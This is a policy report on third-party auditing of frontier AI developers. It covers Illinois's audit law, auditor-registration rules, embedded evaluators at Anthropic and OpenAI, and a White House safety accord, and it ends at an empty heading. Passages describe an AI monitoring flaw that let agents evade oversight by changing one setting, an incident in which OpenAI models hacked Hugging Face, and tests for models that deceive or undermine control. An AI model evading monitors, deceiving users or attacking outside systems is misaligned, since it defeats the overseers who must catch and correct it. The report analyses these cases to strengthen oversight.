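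The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes harm spread across many separate incidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice to a million people.

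### What the auditor has to check

From January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects the weights, and how it manages risks from models that its own staff use. The auditor checks compliance with this part of the law, including whether the developer followed its framework, published a report with each new model, and sent the state regular summaries of any risk assessments of internal use.

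The auditor doesn't have to check whether a company complies with the sections on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. This gap is strange because a company that hid an incident from the state could still get a clean audit, unless hiding it also broke a promise in the framework.

Suppose a company's framework promises to repeat its weapons tests after every major update, but the company runs them after only three of the five major updates it makes in a year. If the auditor considers this a material deviation, the report must describe the two missed tests and the company's reasons for missing them, and include any recommendations. If a second company does the same but its framework promises to repeat the tests "where appropriate", its auditor may have nothing to report.

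Mökander and colleagues argued in 2023 that checking conduct against a fixed standard was not enough for language models. In Illinois the company also writes much of the standard. The Act limits this freedom by listing ten subjects that every framework must cover and by requiring the company to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that replaced "after every major update" with "where appropriate" would therefore have to justify the change publicly. Finnemore and Sikkink would look for that kind of justification as a sign of a norm.

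The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of compliance have been designated and given real power. The audit is therefore mainly of governance, and the Act does not require the auditor to test a model. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a company could perhaps satisfy this by describing a very small role for them.

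### Access, independence and publication

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including full versions of documents it published with redactions. But it can restrict note-taking, forbid copies and require the auditor to read the materials on company premises. These limits help protect trade secrets and security, but they could make it hard for an auditor to support a finding or compare one year with the next.

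The Act mentions materials but not interviews or access to a model. An auditor could reasonably argue that judging whether a safety manager has real power requires talking to people. The company may reject that argument if it can easily find a less demanding auditor.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest. The Act sets no limit on how many years a company can keep the same auditor, so an auditor may still worry about losing next year's fee.

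Auditors must have shown that they are competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards are much less developed for AI safety than for company accounts, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both plausibly say that they had complied.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy with appropriate redactions. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. An Illinois developer would find it much harder to withhold an audit it disliked than a New York City employer, who could decline to post one and claim that the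 city's law didn't apply.

The Act does not settle whether state officials can demand an unredacted audit report. The company must give the emergency management agency and the attorney general access to the report on request, but only "with redactions". Elsewhere, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them.

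### Start dates and fines

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later. A company that becomes large enough after that date gets 90 days before it has to arrange an audit. The Act requires companies to hire an auditor annually but sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, notes in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that the delay gives people in AI safety about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need.

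A developer that skips an audit or violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. Only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the biggest developers. The EU's maximum fine is at least 3% of annual revenue.

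An unfavorable audit doesn't stop a company from releasing a model, but a candid account of how the company broke its own framework would be useful evidence for the attorney general. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks and look for lenient auditors.

### The bills that came before

California legislators had already tried to require such audits in 2024. Their bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone used it in high-risk settings.

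That objection concerns the bill's coverage more than its audits. It has some merit, because a large model that summarises recipes may do less harm than a small one that controls medical equipment. But developers sell general-purpose models to customers in both settings, and some dangers that worried the bill's supporters, such as help with making weapons, don't depend on a particular customer.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but not to have it audited. New York then adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, and amended it. MultiState says that advocates pushed for outside audits in both states but that neither law kept the requirement.

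Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, but Illinois added a yearly audit. The California law that Newsom signed also uses a size threshold, so his complaint about judging a model by its size can't explain why the state has no audit duty. He may have accepted the threshold because the duties attached to it were lighter.

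At least one other Illinois bill in the same session, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, proposed outside audits of large developers, along with rules on chatbots and children. SB 315 went through four floor amendments before the state senate passed it on 21 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

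In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Edly-Allen defended the law as a way to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't explain why an auditor would catch problems that a published framework wouldn't. The case for auditing is that readers of a framework can see what a company promised but can't check whether it kept the promise.

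### Who is allowed to audit

Illinois lets each developer decide who is competent to audit it. California and Virginia do not require developers to have an audit, but they have started working out who should be allowed to conduct one.

| Measure | Status | Must developers have an audit? | Rules for auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No financial interest in the client, no pay that depends on the result |
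| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Adopted, then amended | No | None |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No | Voluntary designation, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No | Compulsory registration from January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026 | No | A study of licensing |

Newsom signed both of the newer California bills on 9 September 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risk. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing these auditors and procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI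 safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

These organisations can charge the companies they assess a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. They must not depend on the client in their operations or management. The European code uses almost the same words for its independent evaluators, but also rules out financial dependence, which California addresses through its fee rules.

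An analysis by the California Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 813 with a dedicated safety commission and two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for developers that go well beyond it. The final law has neither the commission nor the second tier, which could have let careful developers prove that they were doing more than the minimum.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the result a voluntary framework, and the law doesn't require anyone to hire one of these organisations to develop or sell a model. Some developers may still decide that an audit is worth the fee, because if someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under the new standards counts as relevant evidence, though not as conclusive proof.

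The second law, AB 1405, makes registration compulsory from January 2029 for anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit checks internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so an ordinary red-teaming exercise probably doesn't count. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements.

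Registered auditors can't seek or accept a job with a client while they are auditing it. An earlier version extended this ban for 12 months afterwards and barred auditors from examining a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law more broadly prohibits any relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair independence. This might cover the same cases, but a fixed period would have been easier to enforce.

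Virginia is still at the research stage. HB 797 tells a legislative commission on technology to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for third-party audits, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Business groups opposed the California bills. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. She said a register without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and breed distrust. According to Citizen Portal, which reported the testimony, the head of the Transparency Coalition replied that the bill was a good first step and compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses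 rely on.

Bennett's argument is strong but incomplete. Registration mainly requires auditors to pay a fee, disclose information and follow rules of conduct, and a customer could easily mistake a registration number for proof of skill. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to publish criteria for expertise a year before registration becomes compulsory, but the criteria apply only to auditors that seek the special designation. The objection is more serious for Illinois, where audits will begin in 2028 even if there is no agreement by then on how to do them.

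The comparison with accounting has limits too. Financial auditors can count money and compare their totals with bank records, but nobody has an equivalent way to measure how close a model is to helping someone build a weapon.

### What a more thorough audit could contain

In January 2026, six months before Illinois acted, Brundage and colleagues gave the fullest account of what such an audit might involve. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep but secure access to non-public information.

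This proposal is wider than the Illinois law. It covers the company's computing hardware and the social effects of its products, as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and theft. It also defines frontier AI by what a model can do, so any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests would qualify, even if it was trained cheaply. But somebody would have to run the tests and decide what counts as a year behind, whereas a developer can check for itself whether a model will exceed a computing threshold before training begins.

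To compare the lowest and highest of the proposal's four assurance levels, suppose a developer states that none of its models, including those it uses only internally, can give expert-level help with a biological weapon.

At the lowest level, auditors could say only that they found no evidence against the claim for the public version they tested. They couldn't say much about an internal model, because they would know only what the company told them.

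At the highest level, auditors wouldn't have to trust the company's list of models. They might compare the computing its machines could have done with the computing it can account for. The figures below are invented and cover three months.

| Use of the machines | Operations |
|---|---|
| Maximum possible | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Training runs that the company disclosed | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Answering customers | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
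| **Unexplained** | **0.5 × 10²⁶** |

The unexplained computing power is half of Illinois's threshold, which is too little to train a new frontier model from scratch under that definition but ample for retraining an existing model to be better at biology. The auditors would have to find out whether the machines stood idle or somebody used them for an unlisted model. They would look for independent evidence, such as electricity use, since the company might have altered its logs.

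If auditors accounted for all of it and tested every model they found, they could conclude that the company had no significant undisclosed models, even if its managers had tried to hide one. They still couldn't prove that no expert would ever get dangerous help from the models they tested, so more access removes doubts about the company's honesty faster than doubts about the tests.

An Illinois audit would fall somewhere between the lower levels. The auditor sees confidential records and judges internal controls, which goes beyond the lowest level, but may never access a model, which even the lowest level requires. The timing requirement is also weaker. Brundage and colleagues want a new review after each major release or serious incident, whereas a company covered by the Illinois law could release its most powerful model the day after an audit and not be audited again for a year.

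### A warning about badly designed assessments

The Center for Democracy & Technology supports outside assessment in principle but warned in September 2026 that a poorly designed system could miss the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cited New York City's hiring law as too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

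Illinois is exposed to the second danger because its auditors don't have to look at discrimination, privacy or harm to individual users. A reader who sees that a company "passed its safety audit" may not realise that these were optional. The third danger depends on how companies use the reports. A redacted report with a favourable summary could reassure customers and legislators while leaving out the pages that would have worried them.

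There is also a limit to what any auditor can confirm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that experts have reached little agreement on the key risks. An auditor can therefore establish that a company ran its weapons test on time and recorded the score correctly, without knowing whether the score is a good measure of weapons risk.

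### Could a federal law replace the state audits?

Many companies would prefer a single national rule. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two bills because they would create separate state rules while national and international standards were still developing. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, likewise describe the Illinois law as part of a patchwork.

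So far the state laws are fairly similar. Three large states now use almost the same definitions, and a developer can publish one framework that satisfies all of them. The audit requirement also applies to the company as a whole, so a developer in California that sells its model in Illinois needs only one audit. The cost would rise if New York later required an audit with different rules on who may do it or what it must cover. That possibility is a much stronger argument for coordinating the requirements than for having none.

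Supporters of state laws reply that the federal government has no requirement of its own for states to coordinate with. Before signing SB 315, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. Newsom called for strong national rules when signing the California bills. Members of Congress have proposed outside assessments, but in late October 2026 the Transparency Coalition still described compliance with federal law as something auditors would check "eventually".

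OpenAI's position is between the two camps. It supported both California bills while urging Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. A capability-based rule would avoid the weakness of Illinois's computing threshold. Whether it would be stricter overall depends on who measures the capabilities and whether Congress would let states keep their own audits.

Congress could pre-empt the state audits by forbidding states to regulate the subject at all. This would give companies the single rule they want, but if the federal law did not require audits, the country would lose its only compulsory audits of frontier developers, possibly before the first one took place.

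The Illinois Act requires the emergency management agency to designate any federal law, regulation or guidance that is substantially equivalent to its own rules, and a developer can then comply with that instead. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. A voluntary agreement, such as the accord that developers have reached with the White House, would probably not be enough. A developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rules also breaks the Illinois law, so the attorney general could still fine it.

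The Illinois Act also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so cities such as Chicago can't add their own audit requirements.

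## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the White House accord

Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028, but some developers have promised to accept outside scrutiny sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI offered to host embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but are based at the developer, with access like an employee's. Later that month six companies signed an accord at the White House that includes outside audits. Both promises are voluntary, and OpenAI's first embedded evaluators have much less access than its chief executive offered.

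### What METR saw and could publish

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR, which grew out of the team that tested GPT-4, to review a report on "sabotage risk". This is the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) received the report with and without redactions. According to the full review, METR also saw sample data from earlier alignment tests and a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment. It had more access than in any of its previous evaluations. It tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on evidence the public couldn't see.

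Anthropic repeated the exercise in early 2026 with a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It said it had redacted text that could help people misuse the model, or that was so commercially sensitive that the public benefit didn't justify publishing it. It asked reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) considered how much Anthropic had redacted, how material the redactions were, whether the stated reasons were good, and whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. It revised the report during the review, so METR reviewed both the February and March versions.

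This process gives readers some protection against a developer redacting whatever embarrasses it, because someone outside the company has read both versions. But a reviewer of a written report mostly sees the evidence the developer chose to include.

METR's work on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was closer to a test, but still limited. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run a few of its own tests through an API. It was not paid. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then edit, and approved the final version.

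Anthropic had even more control over a review that METR published on 20 October under terms agreed before the September offer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. It did neither, and METR made small changes after the company's feedback but altered no conclusions. That is reassuring about this review but less so about the arrangement, because the public would probably never hear of a review that a company had vetoed.

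For a May 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also answered a detailed questionnaire from METR on their models' abilities, their own use of AI and how they monitor it. Some of the answers were not in any public document.

None of these companies had firmly promised to keep inviting outsiders. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies provided for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provided for them "when available and feasible".

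### Two visits that came before the offers

METR tried working inside a developer before any chief executive publicly offered this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes two such visits.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. These systems covered only activity they identified as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could evade them by changing a single setting so that its activity appeared to come from somewhere else. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

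This is probably the best evidence so far for putting evaluators inside a company. A tester with API access could have sent the model prompts for months without finding the flaw, because it was in the software around the model. A reader of a risk report would have learned of it only if Anthropic already knew about it.

The second visit followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to be there for two days but were there for six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to clear up questions about the data. They still could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

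### What Amodei and Altman offered

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted leading developers to be able to make commitments about how fast they develop AI, and argued that outsiders would have to verify those commitments. He proposed that each company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei compared the role to that of bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies.

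Anthropic offered evaluators desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, though Charnock and colleagues don't report a specific commitment from either.

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one principle, the company should have time before publication to fix the problems assessors find.

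Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw, since early disclosure could help attackers. But if an evaluator finds that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, nobody outside can exploit the finding, and a delay mainly gives the company time to prepare its response.

### What independent evaluators asked for

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the audit researchers Miles Brundage and Miranda Bogen. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) wanted all frontier companies to host evaluators, on five conditions:

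- **Independence:** AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and don't make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- **Variety:** Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and they can say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company.
- **Transparency:** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms. The company may redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' privacy.
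- **Protection from retaliation:** A company can't punish an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator's funding is secure enough to survive one.
- **Access:** Evaluators can use the same relevant systems, data and offices as the senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff one-on-one.

Some signatories worked for organisations that might get this work, including the non-profit evaluators METR and Transluce, so they had an interest in developers hosting more evaluators. They had less obvious reason to ask for terms so strict that a developer might refuse, and the letter also calls for wider access for other researchers.

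GovAI's paper appeared three days later and covers the practical arrangements in more detail. Charnock and colleagues ask what evaluators should examine, how they gather information, when they come, how long they stay and on what terms, what they publish, and whom they tell about a serious problem.

Their most demanding recommendation is to keep evaluators inside the companies permanently. Developers constantly give their internal models new tools and permissions, so evaluators who check in March may learn little about the systems in use by June. Other industries already have resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every power plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. But these inspectors work for the government, so they can stay after an unwelcome report, whereas a company that volunteers to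 host evaluators can ask them to leave.

Charnock and colleagues take the developers' worries seriously. An evaluator working in the office may overhear secrets unrelated to the assessment. Information a company shares may also end up in court, as when a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that invites scrutiny takes on these risks while its less open rivals avoid them. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised workspaces, company-managed computers and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Senior US bank examiners must similarly wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised.

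One suggested protection would go too far. Charnock and colleagues say a contract could even let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company leave as soon as it learned that the findings were bad.

### OpenAI's first embedded evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers how the company and its assessors will settle disputes, disclose conflicts of interest and handle publication.

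Apollo's project will place six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they all work full-time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's visit to Anthropic in March. Apollo's team will look for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors, including whether training rewards such behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

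Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. The table compares them with the two September proposals.

| Question | AI Evaluator Forum | Charnock and colleagues | Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Models, serious incidents, training, deployment and safeguards | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and alignment | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
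| What can they see? | Whatever senior staff doing similar work can see | Systems, staff and documents, with a reason for any refusal | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| How long do they stay? | No set period | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When do they come? | No set schedule | Always there, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Once, from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
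| On what terms? | No ownership, other significant business or pay tied to findings | Access, independence, security and legal protection agreed in advance | No payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
| What do they publish? | Findings and evidence after limited redaction | A detailed report at least every quarter | A report that OpenAI can ask to redact, with no results on internal-only models |
| Whom do they tell about problems? | The board, directly | A senior safety employee, then the board | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee |

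Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results from internal-only models could matter a great deal, because much of the argument for embedded evaluators concerns models that developers use internally before anyone else can test them. Suppose Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users in a third of test conversations, while the released models rarely do. Transluce can give the full result to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also publish its findings on the released models and say that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, but it can't publish the result for the unreleased model.

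Other researchers were disappointed too. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to employees matters because they can point out what an evaluator has missed.

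OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they have a process for getting OpenAI to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

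The absence of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but the Forum and GovAI had both published descriptions of good terms two months earlier, and Altman had already promised employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the pilots did not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz worried was a retreat to an easier promise.

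### The dispute over publication

A month after their chief executives endorsed editorial freedom, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks whom Reuters cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. Possible precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

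The second precaution would have a disadvantage for the public, because an evaluator who has seen the monitoring at both companies can tell whether one is unusually weak, and few people are qualified to do this work. A waiting period between assignments would address much of the same concern and still let evaluators build experience.

The companies have real secrets to protect, and some are dangerous as well as valuable. A description of how a developer uses AI to speed up its research could help a less careful competitor do the same. But another person with experience of the developers told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

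METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and left it free to state its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

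METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. This is better than silently leaving things out, because readers know that a gap exists and roughly where it is.

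Readers still have to trust METR, more than usual in this case. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what it showed overall. Other experts, who can't see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

The access did let METR disagree with Anthropic. In a separate review of the company's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. Anthropic let METR publish that view, which counts against the idea that redaction rights always produce a flattering report. This doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator concluded that the risk was high.

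### Who chooses the evaluators, and how close they are

Anthropic and OpenAI pick the organisations that assess them. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable, since no company would give a laptop and a building pass to someone it had not checked. But this power could also let a company reject an evaluator it finds inconvenient without having to explain why.

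In its letter, the Forum tells companies what kind of evaluator to use but leaves the choice to them. The secure funding it calls for would help an evaluator survive a lost contract, but would not help it regain access to the company. METR and Transluce have both assessed companies without being paid by them, so the need for future access may put more pressure on them than money does.

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, lacks independence, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges credits METR for disclosing this but thinks the problem is worse than METR suggests. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client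 would normally have to stay off the audit, and Gyges suspects that METR might have to withdraw altogether if the same rule applied to it.

The comparison with accountants is useful, but accountants are much easier to replace than evaluators. An accounting firm with a conflict can send somebody else. Few people know enough about frontier models to find a flaw like the one in Anthropic's monitoring, and many of them have worked with, studied with or befriended people at the companies. A strict rule against such ties might leave only independent evaluators who would miss the flaw. The shortage is a reason to train more evaluators and publish the ties of existing ones, but it doesn't make those ties harmless.

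Evaluators who work inside the company and have lunch with its safety team every day may start to see problems as the team does, or avoid criticism that would hurt colleagues they like. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that people from the evaluator's organisation who don't work at the company should periodically review the findings. These reviews would help most with errors of judgement, but they might not reveal that the embedded evaluator had failed to ask an important question.

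The AI Evaluator Forum has its own standard for independence, AEF-1, which METR and Transluce use. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and offers of future work. An evaluator owned by a competitor of the assessed company must disclose that ownership, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

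To show how these gaps combine, Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to found an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that he would lose the job and any future evaluations if his report were critical.

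The family is a caricature of real incentives. Bak-Coleman's earlier article traced links between the Forum's members and the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and people who move between the two. These links don't prove that anybody softened a finding, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold is some evidence against that. But outsiders who can't see the redacted evidence have little to rely on except the evaluator's independence, so the gaps in the standard matter more when a report is heavily redacted.

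Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in a company "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to focus on confirming or refuting specific safety claims by the developer. That would bring their work closer to an audit, since a reader could compare each claim with the evaluators' verdict.

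### The accord of 29 September

Two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump at the White House and signed an accord on AI safety. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella supports embedded evaluators.

The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits. Each company is to monitor its models for risks, establish internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of its board is to oversee the findings and the company's response. The accord is public, unlike the government's confidential framework for testing models before release.

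The accord also differs in subject from the 2023 White House promises, in which companies agreed to have outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour. Under the accord, outsiders assess the company's controls, and directors are supposed to read the results. A company with good red-teamers and a management that ignored them could easily have kept the 2023 promise, but it would find the accord harder to satisfy, at least if the auditor and the committee did their jobs.

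Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) noted that the accord is voluntary, and Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reported that it creates no legally binding rules. The webindia123 article *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) described it as a moral obligation that did not rule out legislation, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering binding rules. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) was more critical, summarising the terms as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves.

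The possibility of legislation could give the signatories a reason to comply, since visible failures would strengthen the case for a law. But failures would be visible only if the companies disclosed who audited them and what the auditors found, or if the government checked their compliance.

### Who counts as an auditor?

The accord's biggest gap may be that it doesn't define independence, as Avani Desai pointed out in a *Fortune* article in November. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

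One signatory could hire the consultants who designed its safety controls to spend two weeks confirming that the controls exist. Another could give an unconnected team six months, full records and access to its unreleased models. Both could truthfully say that an outside auditor had assessed them. A hospital choosing between their models might see two favourable reports and have no way to tell that the first provides little evidence of safety.

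Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Accreditation could provide a further check on their competence. Desai also thinks a good assessment needs both technical evaluators who understand how models behave and assurance professionals who know how to examine controls and evidence.

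Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses. Rules that favoured accredited assessors would probably bring Schellman business and might exclude small non-profits such as METR, which have found flaws that a conventional auditor could easily have missed. But the criticism of the accord doesn't depend on Desai's motives, because anyone can check that the text lacks the definition. By then, the Forum's letter, the European code and the Illinois law had each offered at least part of one.

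### The deadlines agreed in December

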